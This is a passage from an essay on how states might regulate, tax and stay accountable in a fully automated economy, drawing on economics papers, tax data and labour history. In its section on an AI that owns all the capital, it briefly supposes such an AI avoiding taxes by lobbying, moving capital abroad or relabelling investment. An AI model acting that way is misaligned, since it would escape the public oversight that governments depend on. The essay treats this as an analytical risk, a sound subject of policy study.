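*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that the research firm BNEF warned the pause could cost projects up to $15 billion. Many of the projects in the queue might never have gone ahead. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects requesting over 474 gigawatts, while the state's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. In September ERCOT conditionally gave its top status to 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts and excluded 373 others from Batch Zero.

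The pause is good evidence that officials can stop a plant before it opens. ERCOT did not have to send anyone to the sites or persuade a manager to obey, so the same order would work on a company with no people. The pause is much weaker evidence that officials can stop plants already running, because the order did not disconnect any.

The commission's staff have also proposed a standard contract for large power users and asked whether to forbid transferring it to another company. Such a ban would make it harder for a firm to switch to a friendlier state's company law in the way LoPucki describes, because the new company could own the factory but might have no right to electricity.

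### Would strict states fall behind?

Binder gives the fullest version of the argument from competition. He expects that a US state with rules strict enough to keep robots out would lose the new factories to more lenient neighbours, which would grow rich from them. He argues that if the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. This argument assumes that capital can move, that growth brings power, and that strict states cannot keep out goods made elsewhere.

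The difficulty of moving a battery plant matters less if industry grows as fast as Binder expects. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that pace, roughly three quarters of the factories that exist two years from now would be new, and investors could choose where to build them.

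Strict rules can delay growth once or slow it permanently. Suppose three states start with the same amount of industry. The first doubles it every year. The second does the same after a single delay of six months, and the third has rules that stretch every doubling to two years. Their industry, as a multiple of what they started with, would then be:

| After | No delay | One six-month delay | Doubling every two years |
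|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 years | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| 6 years | 64 | 45 | 8 |

The state with the single delay stays at about 71% of the first state's size, however long they compete. The state with permanently slower growth falls to an eighth of the first state's size after six years. Competitive pressure is much weaker at today's growth rates, since a country that grows by 2% a year instead of 3% is only about 6% behind after six years.

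Binder's work also gives states a reason to keep some of their rules. Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him, summarises his main result as roughly annual doubling even under "heavy regulation". If that is right, a state could require insurance, logs and pollution controls without falling far behind, and competition would mainly hurt states that imposed outright bans or very long delays. But small delays also compound. Rules that stretched each doubling from 12 months to 13 would leave a state about 27% smaller than its rival after six years.

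The second premise, that growth brings power, seems right if machines make the weapons. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world and why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage.

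An authoritarian government may be able to clear a village for a factory without waiting for the villagers' lawsuits. But it can also jail the factory's owners more easily than a democracy can, so it need not be lenient with them. The state could therefore keep control over firms even if residents could no longer object.

### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

US states already compete to be the legal home of companies. Delaware collected $2,050.4 million in company taxes and fees in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly $2,000 per resident, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations 2025 Annual Report*. Fasken estimates that this revenue is about a third of the state's total, while Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* puts the share from franchise taxes and related fees at 25% to 30%. The Delaware Department of Finance's *2025 Fiscal Notebook Section 1* reports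 general revenue of $6,404 per resident, which implies a share of about 31%.

Delaware depends heavily on companies, so it has reason to keep them happy. After Tesla and other well-known companies left, it passed a law in 2025 that limits shareholders' access to company records for use in lawsuits and narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder. Daily Journal's *Delaware Fights to Keep its Corporate Crown Amid the Rising 'DExit' Trend* (2026) reports that Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026. About 28 companies moved their legal home to Nevada in 2025. By May 2026, ten had moved to Texas that year, more than in all of 2025.

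This fits the argument that states compete for companies, but few companies have left Delaware. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the number of companies and other entities registered there rose by about 130,000 in 2025, to more than 2.28 million. Mondaq's *Insight* counts about 60 US public companies that have changed their legal home since January 2024. About half of them left Delaware, and about 30% moved to it.

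Delaware also refused to match its rivals on shareholder arbitration. Akin's *Is It Time To DExit?* notes that the state banned company rules that force shareholders into arbitration, while Texas and Nevada allowed them.

Scholars disagree about how much the departures threaten Delaware. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), Stephen Bainbridge thinks they pose little danger, while Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman see new signs that the state's advantages are eroding. Edwards has a professional interest in the question because he joined a law firm in March to advise companies based in Nevada.

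This competition probably doesn't carry over to factories. A company can change its legal home with a vote and some paperwork, without moving any machines. Delaware also collects fees from companies that do most of their business elsewhere, so other states suffer most of the harm if Delaware's rules are too weak. But a state with a battery plant gets the pollution and the strain on the grid along with the tax revenue, and the people who live near the plant can vote there.

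Data centres are more like factories, and some of the places that compete for them tightened their rules at the same time. Utility Dive reports that in July 2026, a month before Texas acted, New York halted new approvals for up to a year. In September, DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications. Abbott had supported data centres as recently as 2025, according to The Real Deal (2026). This is evidence against a general race to loosen rules, though states would be much more tempted to loosen them if a neighbouring state's industry doubled every year.

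### Keeping out the goods

A state with strict rules may keep automated factories out and still buy what they make. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 but still imports electricity from France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants.

The state can respond by setting conditions on access to its market. It could require every battery maker that sells there to carry insurance and keep records of its AI manager's decisions, wherever the plant is. A company that sells 40% of its batteries there would probably accept rules that add 5% to its costs. The European Union has a similar rule for carbon. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a charge based on the emissions from making them.

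Market access has two weaknesses as a form of control. First, customs officers can test a battery, but they can't tell from it how the AI ran the factory. Second, a production web doesn't need foreign customers. Binder expects the automated sector eventually to need nothing from the rest of the economy, but in his model this takes time because machine tools are scarce at first and electricity generation takes about four years to double. Foreign suppliers and buyers would have the most bargaining power in those early years.

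Export controls on chips can affect even an economy without foreign customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain as a precedent for such controls failing. To protect its lead in the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery. Smugglers still took out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the bans.

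Chip controls should hold up better, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, even with the blueprints. Better software can still weaken the controls. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for computer vision, one that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 9 months and one that it halves every 16. If other kinds of AI improved at the same rate, a country with only a tenth of the chips it needed would have enough after about 2.5 to 4.4 years, even without smuggling in more.

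States can also agree on minimum standards, which can work even when some countries are lax. For example, an owner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia, but inspectors in other countries can detain it in port if it breaks international safety rules. Port inspectors could similarly detain goods from automated factories if governments agreed on what to check.

Binder doubts that international agreements would hold. Even if the United States and China both gave up automation, he argues, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and "someone would say yes". This is a strong objection to a worldwide ban but a weaker one to a minimum standard, because a country gains less by avoiding the cost of compliance than by capturing a whole industry that others have banned.

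### Regulation as a brake on growth

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could produce *explosive growth*, which they define as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will prevent this, because the economic gains would be enormous, AI would bring military advantages, and the falling cost of training AI makes rules harder to enforce over time. They accept that large computing sites are easier to regulate because of their size, as the Texas pause has since confirmed.

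One type of rule they consider would reserve certain work for people, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms. In their model, if people must do a fraction *f* of all tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output can rise by at most a factor of *f* to the power (1 − ρ)/ρ. Here ρ is a negative number, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another.

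| Share of tasks reserved for people | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 400 times | 89 times | 20 times |

If output rises eightfold over 20 years, it grows by about 11% a year, far below the threshold for explosive growth. A hundredfold rise requires growth of about 26% a year over 20 years, or about 58% a year over ten. A law that reserved a quarter of all tasks for people could therefore prevent explosive growth, while a law that covered only hospitals and courtrooms probably couldn't.

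Binder similarly calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, which matches the bottom right of the table. He expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks by then. They may do so for tasks that machines cannot do yet, but a task that the law reserves for people stays reserved until legislators change the law. Legislators would be under heavy pressure to change it if other countries had no such law.

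Nuclear power is a usable technology that many countries held back. US utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, though partly because fossil fuels were cheap and reactors were expensive to build. This suggests that a country can turn down a technology for a long time if it has good substitutes. Coal and gas could replace reactors, but a country that gave up automated industry might find no comparable substitute.

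For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. But that spread has been limited. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though more could build them. A similar record for AI would leave most countries with rules that worked, though it might not prevent explosive growth worldwide, since a few large countries could produce it by themselves.

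Governments can also keep control of companies while the economy grows fast. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year as it caught up with richer countries. During those years its government could still close a factory or jail its owner.

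## Taxing production that employs nobody

A government that can close a factory can usually tax it too. But rich countries have built their tax systems around wages, and a fully automated battery plant pays none. If such plants spread, governments will have to raise money from other sources, which may change whom they need to listen to.

### How much revenue depends on work

In the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), personal income tax supplied an average of 23.7% of tax revenue in 2023, and social security contributions another 25.5%, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The combined share of nearly half slightly overstates how much tax revenue depends on work, because people also pay income tax on investments and pensions.

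| 2023 | Personal income tax and social contributions | Corporate tax | VAT and other consumption taxes | All taxes as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 49.2% | 11.9% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
| United States | 63.5% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 25.6% |
| Germany | 64.8% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 37.3% |
| Ireland | 46.7% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 21.3% |
| Norway | 45.2% | 28.8% | 23.0% | 41.6% |
| Colombia | 14.3% | 32.4% | 39.5% | 22.1% |

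Colombia raises very little from personal income tax and social contributions, but it also collects much less revenue overall, partly because it is poorer.

Automation hasn't visibly eroded tax revenue yet. Average tax revenue across OECD countries reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and taxes on labour drove the increase (OECD, 2025). *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) concludes that the effect of automation on revenue depends on the technology and on how far it has spread.

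### When wages shrink

Suppose a country's output is 100. Workers earn 60 of it and pay 25% in tax, while owners of capital earn 40 and pay 15%. Revenue is 15 + 6, or 21% of output. If automation cuts the *labour share*, the part of national income paid for work, to 10%, the same rates raise 2.5 + 13.5, or 16%. To get back to 21% without changing the tax rate on wages, the government has to raise the rate on capital income to about 20.6%, since (21 − 2.5) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.206.

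That increase is fairly small, and automation would presumably raise output as well. If output grew tenfold, the old rates would bring in 160, more than seven times the original revenue. Even the wage bill would rise, from 60 to 100.

The government has more difficulty replacing workers' lost pay if they lose their jobs quickly and output grows slowly. If output only doubles, revenue at the old rates rises from 21 to 32, but workers' take-home pay falls from 45 to 15. To replace the lost 30 and keep its other spending unchanged, the government would need 51, which requires a rate of about 26% on capital income. The tax news site RegFollower reports an average statutory corporate tax rate of 21.2%, down from 28.0% in 2000. The rates in this example are therefore not extreme, but the government has to be able to collect the tax.

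Taxing wages more heavily would not solve the problem. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that a wage tax can raise, given that people work less if they keep less of their pay. If *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the maximum is *s* ÷ (1 + *εs*) of output. With *ε* at 0.5, that is about 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but under 10% when the labour share is 10%. In the second case, the government would need a tax rate of 95% to raise the maximum.

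### Taxing profits

The obvious replacement is a tax on profits, but it can discourage investment. Suppose investors will build a battery plant only if it returns at least 5% a year. If the plant would earn exactly 5%, a 20% profit tax leaves them with 4%, so they don't build it. If it would earn 15% because the company has a monopoly, they keep 12% after tax and still build it. Economists call the 5% the *normal return* and anything above it *economic rent*. Taxing only the rent doesn't discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax rent heavily and mostly leave the normal return alone.

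One way to tax an automated plant without lowering its investors' percentage return is to let the company deduct the plant's whole cost immediately. With a 25% tax, deducting a $10 million plant saves the company $2.5 million, and the government later takes a quarter of what the plant earns. The investors have put in $7.5 million and keep three quarters of the earnings, so their percentage return is the same as without the tax. For this to work, the government must pay out the $2.5 million even if the company has no other profits from which to deduct the plant's cost, and few governments like doing that.

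The deduction leaves a serious gap in the tax, because an automated firm that never pays its owners can spend all its earnings on new machines, deduct the full amount, and owe nothing, year after year. A perpetual fund that owned such firms would benefit in the same way. US corporate tax already has some of this effect, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest. Korinek and Lockwood point out that generous depreciation can even turn the tax on a debt-financed machine into a subsidy.

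### Robots and computing power

In 2017 Bill Gates proposed taxing robots that take people's jobs, partly to replace the tax revenue from those workers' wages. Economists have found some support for a robot tax, but for a different reason.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it helps everyone on a low income, a highly paid non-routine worker can cut their hours and claim the same help. A robot tax raises routine wages and lowers non-routine ones, which makes cutting hours to claim help less tempting and lets the government give more to routine workers.

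In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best automation tax is small and temporary. It is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after, then zero. They assume that people choose their occupation before they start work and can never change it. The tax helps older workers stuck in routine occupations, but a permanent one would give young people less reason to train for other work. The government also has to keep its promise to end the tax, though it will be tempted in every later decade to help whoever is then in routine work. Gates's concern about revenue does not arise in this model, because automation raises output and total tax revenue.

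Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how robots are used. Their formulas depend mainly on how much robots change wages at different income levels. They estimate this from US evidence, including a study which found that one extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4% between 1990 and 2007. Their April 2022 draft gives a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%, but Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article about the journal version, gives 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Both ranges are far below what would keep most jobs from being automated. The best tax may also fall as robots spread, because each additional robot has less effect on inequality.

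These results apply to an economy in which most people still earn wages. Once machines do all the routine work, the tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is zero, because it can no longer raise any routine worker's pay. The model also assumes that robots help engineers and managers, which may be wrong for AI that can do their jobs. Costinot and Werning's estimates have a similar limit, because they rely on wage evidence from before 2007, when the robots in use were mostly factory machines.

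A tax on computing power works much like a robot tax, because chips are also capital. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid both taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces, unless consumption taxes don't raise enough. They are more favourable to a tax on *tokens*, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models generate, if only final customers pay it. A family using AI to plan a holiday would pay the tax, but a battery company using it to design a cell would be exempt, because taxing its tokens would discourage a useful way of making batteries.

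The model leaves out how easy each tax is to enforce, and a compute tax may be easier to enforce than a profit tax. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and read its electricity meter, whereas an AI company's taxable profit depends on what it reports about licences and loans between its subsidiaries.

### Consumption, land and shares

Instead, Korinek and Lockwood recommend replacing taxes on work mainly with consumption taxes. A steady 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because $100 buys $80 worth of goods either way. A consumption tax therefore reaches rich people who live off their investments. It also doesn't discourage saving, as long as people expect the rate to stay the same. By their estimate, a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all US taxes.

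If nobody worked, the rate could go much higher. Suppose an owner spends $1 million a year and the tax adds 900% to every price. She gets $100,000 worth of goods, and the government can share the other $900,000 equally among everyone. She still has a reason to invest well, since the tax rate would be no higher if she spent the money later. In practice, such a tax would encourage smuggling, unrecorded trade and moving abroad. Korinek and Lockwood also note that people would do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. They suggest taxing some goods more than others to limit these distortions.

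Land is hard to hide. A tax on the value of a bare site also doesn't reduce the amount of land, which is why economists have admired the idea since Henry George proposed it in 1879. Korinek and Lockwood extend it to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and datasets that nobody can copy. An automated firm may need these no matter who owns it. Most property taxes today, though, fall on buildings as well as land, and a high tax on mineral deposits could discourage companies from looking for new ones. A country with little valuable land may not raise enough this way.

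The state could also own part of the companies. A sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, would then receive dividends whenever private shareholders did. Korinek and Lockwood see this partly as insurance, because the shares would pay most if AI became very productive, which is also when revenue from taxes on work would shrink most. But a fund that buys shares at market prices already pays for the profits that other investors expect, so it earns more than a normal return only if AI does better than they expected. Unlike taxes, shares would also give the state a vote on who manages the company. The state could not buy into an unowned firm, because it has no shares to sell.

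Companies or governments could also give people shares directly, which some call *universal basic capital*. *Windfall clauses* are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptionally large profits. They cost governments nothing, but a company could abandon its promise unless it was legally binding.

### An AI that owns all the capital

Consumption taxes stop working if AI systems keep most of what they produce. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which one AI entity owns all the capital, uses some of it each year for its own goals and reinvests the rest. They give no weight to the AI's welfare. The government can't tax what the AI spends on its own goals, and people live entirely off a tax on the remaining capital.

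Like someone harvesting a growing forest, the government then has to choose between taking more now and leaving more to grow. Suppose the AI has 100 units of capital, which would grow to 120 in a year after its own spending. A 4% tax on the 120 units takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2. A 20% tax takes 24 and leaves 96, so the capital shrinks. If the rate stays the same every year, the 4% tax raises more each year than the 20% tax from the tenth year onwards.

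In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the yearly gain, so in the forest example it takes 24% of the year's growth. If people put less value on a large gain later, relative to having enough now, the best rate rises to about 11%, which takes nearly two thirds of the growth.

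Corporate tax could be the starting point, since it already applies to legal entities that aren't human. The deductions for new machines would have to be repealed, because they exempt the capital that the tax would now target.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the AI pays its taxes without trying to lower them by lobbying parliament, moving its capital abroad or relabelling investment as spending on its own goals. An entity that owned every power station and data centre could probably bargain hard over its tax rate. The result is useful for choosing a rate if the state still has more bargaining power than the AI, but it gives no reason to expect this. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) offers a more hopeful comparison with earlier changes in public finance, such as modern income tax in the early 20th century and value added tax later. Governments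 introduced these in response to large economic changes, sometimes belatedly.

### Profits that software can book anywhere

Governments already struggle to tax companies whose most valuable property is intangible. Suppose an AI model runs a battery plant in Germany, and the model belongs to a sister company in a country with no corporate tax. Before paying for the model, the plant makes a profit of €100 million a year, on which it would owe about €30 million in German tax. If it pays the sister company €90 million a year to use the model, its profit falls to €10 million and its German tax to about €3 million.

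Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. That price is hard to check if no unrelated company has ever licensed the model. Full automation makes the problem worse, because software fees can make up a larger share of the plant's costs, and none of those costs are wages paid to people in Germany.

The *global minimum tax*, also called Pillar Two, limits the gain by setting a minimum effective rate of 15% for groups with annual revenue above €750 million (Rotfleisch 2026, *U.S. Multinational Corporations Achieve Critical Exemption In OECD Global Minimum Tax*). In the example, the sister company would owe 15% of €90 million, or €13.5 million. The group would still save €13.5 million, half of what it would save without the minimum.

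The country where the sister company is based can collect this top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the *income inclusion rule*. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the *undertaxed profits rule*. A country with no corporate tax therefore gains little by not collecting the top-up, because another government may collect it instead.

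Since 2026 this backup has not applied to American groups. President Trump withdrew US support for the project in January 2025, and Congress then considered extra taxes on people and companies from countries whose taxes it called unfair. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* reports that the G7 agreed to an exemption in June 2025 and the threatened tax was dropped. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted the deal. Groups with a US parent can opt out of both backup rules for financial years starting in 2026 or later, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*.

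The official justification is that the United States already taxes domestic and foreign profits enough. No other country had qualified when the package came out. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* notes that American groups are still subject to top-up taxes collected by the country where the profit arises. So if the battery plant's parent is American and the sister company's country has no such tax, no tax is due under the minimum-tax rules, and only ordinary US tax on foreign profits remains.

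This exemption matters a great deal for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. In *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, Sarson argues that the system has survived because its main backers stayed and the rules give other countries little chance of winning the same treatment. Critics quoted by RegFollower expect billions in lost revenue and say that momentum for tax reform is shifting to the United Nations. Both could be right, because the minimum tax can keep working for European and Asian groups while constraining the companies most likely to own advanced AI much less.

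Ownerless firms could also fall outside the rules. The €750 million threshold applies to a group's combined revenue, and a group normally has a parent company. If one program ran a hundred of Bayern's ownerless LLCs, each with €10 million in revenue, they would earn €1 billion together but might not count as a group.

### Tax breaks without jobs

Governments may also choose to tax AI companies lightly. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt computing power used to develop AI from any early compute tax, to avoid slowing investment. The January 2026 package protects some tax incentives, including US credits for research, from top-up taxes. A country could go further and offer AI companies a long tax holiday to encourage them to build there, perhaps alongside a new company form such as the one in Argentina's bill.

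The usual argument for giving a factory a tax break is that it creates jobs. If a plant employs 1,000 people at $60,000 each and they pay a quarter of their wages in tax, the government collects $15 million a year even if the company pays nothing. A fully automated plant with the same tax break brings in none of that revenue but still needs roads and electricity. Virginia exempted large data centres from sales tax on their equipment but required most of them to create at least 50 jobs, which a fully automated site could not do.

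A low tax could still pay off if it attracted an industry that the state later taxed normally. But the companies might threaten to leave when the tax rose, so a state would do better to tax land or electricity from the start.

### The argument from oil states

Even a government with plenty of revenue might neglect its citizens if it no longer needed their money. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on income from natural resources a *rentier state*. They argue that rulers who depend on taxes have to bargain with the people who pay them, and often have to give them a say in how to spend the money. Instead of bargaining, rulers with oil can buy support with low taxes and public jobs, and pay for a larger police force if that fails.

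In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this argument to AI. If a few automated companies funded the state, it would have less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them.

The best-known statistical test is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, published in 2001 by the political scientist Michael Ross. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, even after he controlled for factors such as income and religion. He found the same pattern outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm exports. Ross found some support for the explanations based on taxes and repression, and for a third, that oil brings wealth without the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

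Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as their history before drilling began. So they followed each country over time, in some cases from the 19th century to 2006, and asked whether it became less democratic as it came to depend more on resources. They found no such effect, and in many tests more resources went with more democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958 while it depended largely on oil.

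Haber and Menaldo's method deals better with lasting differences between countries. It works less well for a country like Saudi Arabia, which has never been a democracy but might have become one without oil. They tried to address this by comparing resource-rich countries with others in the same region.

In a 2014 reply, *The Big Oil Change*, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued that the long time span hides a turning point. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and after that oil made transitions to democracy less likely. If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the money goes straight to the government.

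### Norway

Norway had a parliament, competitive elections and votes for women long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund. Under its budget rule, the government should spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, roughly the expected return after inflation.

Norwegians still pay for much of their government. Personal income tax and social contributions made up 45.2% of tax revenue in 2023, not far below the OECD average, although corporate tax brought in more than twice the average share. The government saved much of the oil money when it could have used more of it to cut personal taxes. Norway's experience suggests that a democracy can stay accountable if it has strong institutions before it gets rich and keeps taxing its citizens afterward.

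Norway is a less reassuring example for full automation, because its economy still depends on Norwegian workers. They can vote, strike and withhold taxes on their wages, while the citizens of a fully automated country might live mostly on government payments. The government could still tax their consumption, but they would be paying with money it had given them, so refusing to pay wouldn't put much pressure on its budget.

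### When private firms pay for the state

A Saudi ruler controls the country's oil company and so gets its money without much bargaining. A government that taxes privately owned automated firms has to get the money from their owners, and can end up depending on them instead of on its citizens. If five firms supply 60% of its revenue in equal parts, losing one would reduce that revenue by 12%.

Ireland may be a closer comparison than any oil state. Corporate tax made up 21.5% of its tax revenue in 2023, and ten corporate groups paid about half of that, or roughly a tenth of all tax revenue. Ireland is still a healthy democracy, but when the European Commission ordered it in 2016 to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court. The EU's highest court ruled against Apple and Ireland in 2024.

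The owners of a mine or a battery plant would have less of this power than a software company because their threats to leave are less credible. Share ownership also matters. If most citizens owned shares, taxing the companies would still mean taxing voters, who could object at the next election. If a few families owned nearly all the shares, the government would have a strong reason to listen to those families first.

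## Strikes, protest and votes when labour is not needed

If a few families owned nearly all the company shares in a fully automated country, everyone else would need some other way to make the government listen. Ordinary people have four kinds of power. They can stop working, cause physical disruption by, for example, blocking a road or breaking a machine, and vote. Those who serve as soldiers, police officers or office staff can also refuse to carry out orders.

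A pessimistic argument concludes that full automation would make all this power disappear:

1. Rulers share wealth and power with ordinary people because they need them to work or fear that they will revolt.
2. Once machines do all the work, rulers no longer need workers.
3. Once machines do the policing, rulers no longer need to fear a revolt.
4. Rulers will therefore stop sharing wealth and power.

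Machines that do all the work end the need for workers. It is much less certain that rulers share power only out of need or fear, or that automated police would protect rulers. The conclusion also depends on rulers being able to take back what people have already won, such as the vote.

### Withholding work

A strike puts pressure on an employer by costing it money. Suppose a container terminal earns $1 million a day and can't move anything without its dockworkers. A strike then costs it $1 million a day. If machines could move 90% of the containers without the strikers, the same strike would cost only $100,000 a day.

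Automation doesn't always weaken strikes gradually. If machines do everything except fasten the containers to the ship, the few people who do that job can still stop the whole terminal. They may have more power than before, since each of them can now hold up more trade. They lose all of that power once a machine can do their job too.

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days (Fortune, 2025). They went back to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, which would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. But the truce depended on reaching an agreement about automation by 15 January 2025. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members. Port operators argued that US ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore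 (Fortune, 2025).

The two sides signed the contract on 11 March 2025. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that it rules out fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction". Ports get more freedom to introduce other technology, but a source close to the talks told Fortune that they would have to hire new workers when they did so. The contract text, published by the employers' alliance USMX, also provides for a committee on new technology. Schuler's *Done Deal* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of the union's members approved the deal. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that it covers 24,000 container workers, well below the number who went on strike.

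The dockworkers won these limits because ports couldn't unload ships without their labour. They used this leverage to postpone full automation, which would remove it. The ban ends with the contract on 30 September 2030, and their bargaining position in the next talks will depend partly on how much work the ports can do by then with fewer people.

Staff at AI companies also have leverage while they are hard to replace. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter puts little pressure on a company unless the signatories might leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and the company reinstated him within days.

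Those employees wanted their boss back, and many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Staff would find it harder to organise the same threat in favour of slower development, which could cost them money. If AI did the research, the threat would have no effect, and the company would also lose the people who could tell outsiders what it was doing.

### The Luddites

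Workers who couldn't win by stopping work have sometimes broken the machines instead. Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites, textile workers in the English Midlands and North, attacked knitting frames, cloth-finishing machines and power looms. Many objected more to low pay and shoddy goods than to the machinery itself. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described such attacks as "collective bargaining by riot", because an employer with broken frames had a reason to negotiate.

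The British state sided with the owners. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. Hobsbawm pointed out that this was more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Some employers had agreed to better terms, but the Luddites did not stop the spread of textile machinery.

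### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm workers had more success two decades later. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and labourers traditionally did it by hand with a flail. It provided up to half of their winter income until farmers began to use threshing machines. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

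The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties. The rioters signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added those listed in official surveys of farming. Across 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 26.1% where a machine was recorded and 13.6% where none was.

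This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew poorly on Britain's heavy clay. Soil therefore affected how many machines farmers bought, but it didn't depend on whether they expected trouble. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots. They had not been more violent before 1830, so a general tendency to unrest is a less likely explanation for the riots.

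The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, with controls for factors such as population density, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The soil-based method gives 6.4 to 6.6 more riots per machine, which seems implausibly high. Missing records could explain much of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records captured about one machine in nine everywhere, the soil-based estimate falls to about 0.7 more riots per real machine.

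Machines led to more unrest where people had fewer alternatives. In parishes close to a manufacturing town, where a labourer could look for other work, the association between machines and riots was a third as strong as in more distant parishes. The association was also stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land on which poor families used to keep a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples. If the results hold, full automation would be more dangerous for a government than the threshing machine was, since no town would have jobs to offer. A regular payment from the state could give people something to live on besides wages, as the common land once did.

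Army units put down the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19. They sent hundreds of other rioters to Australia.

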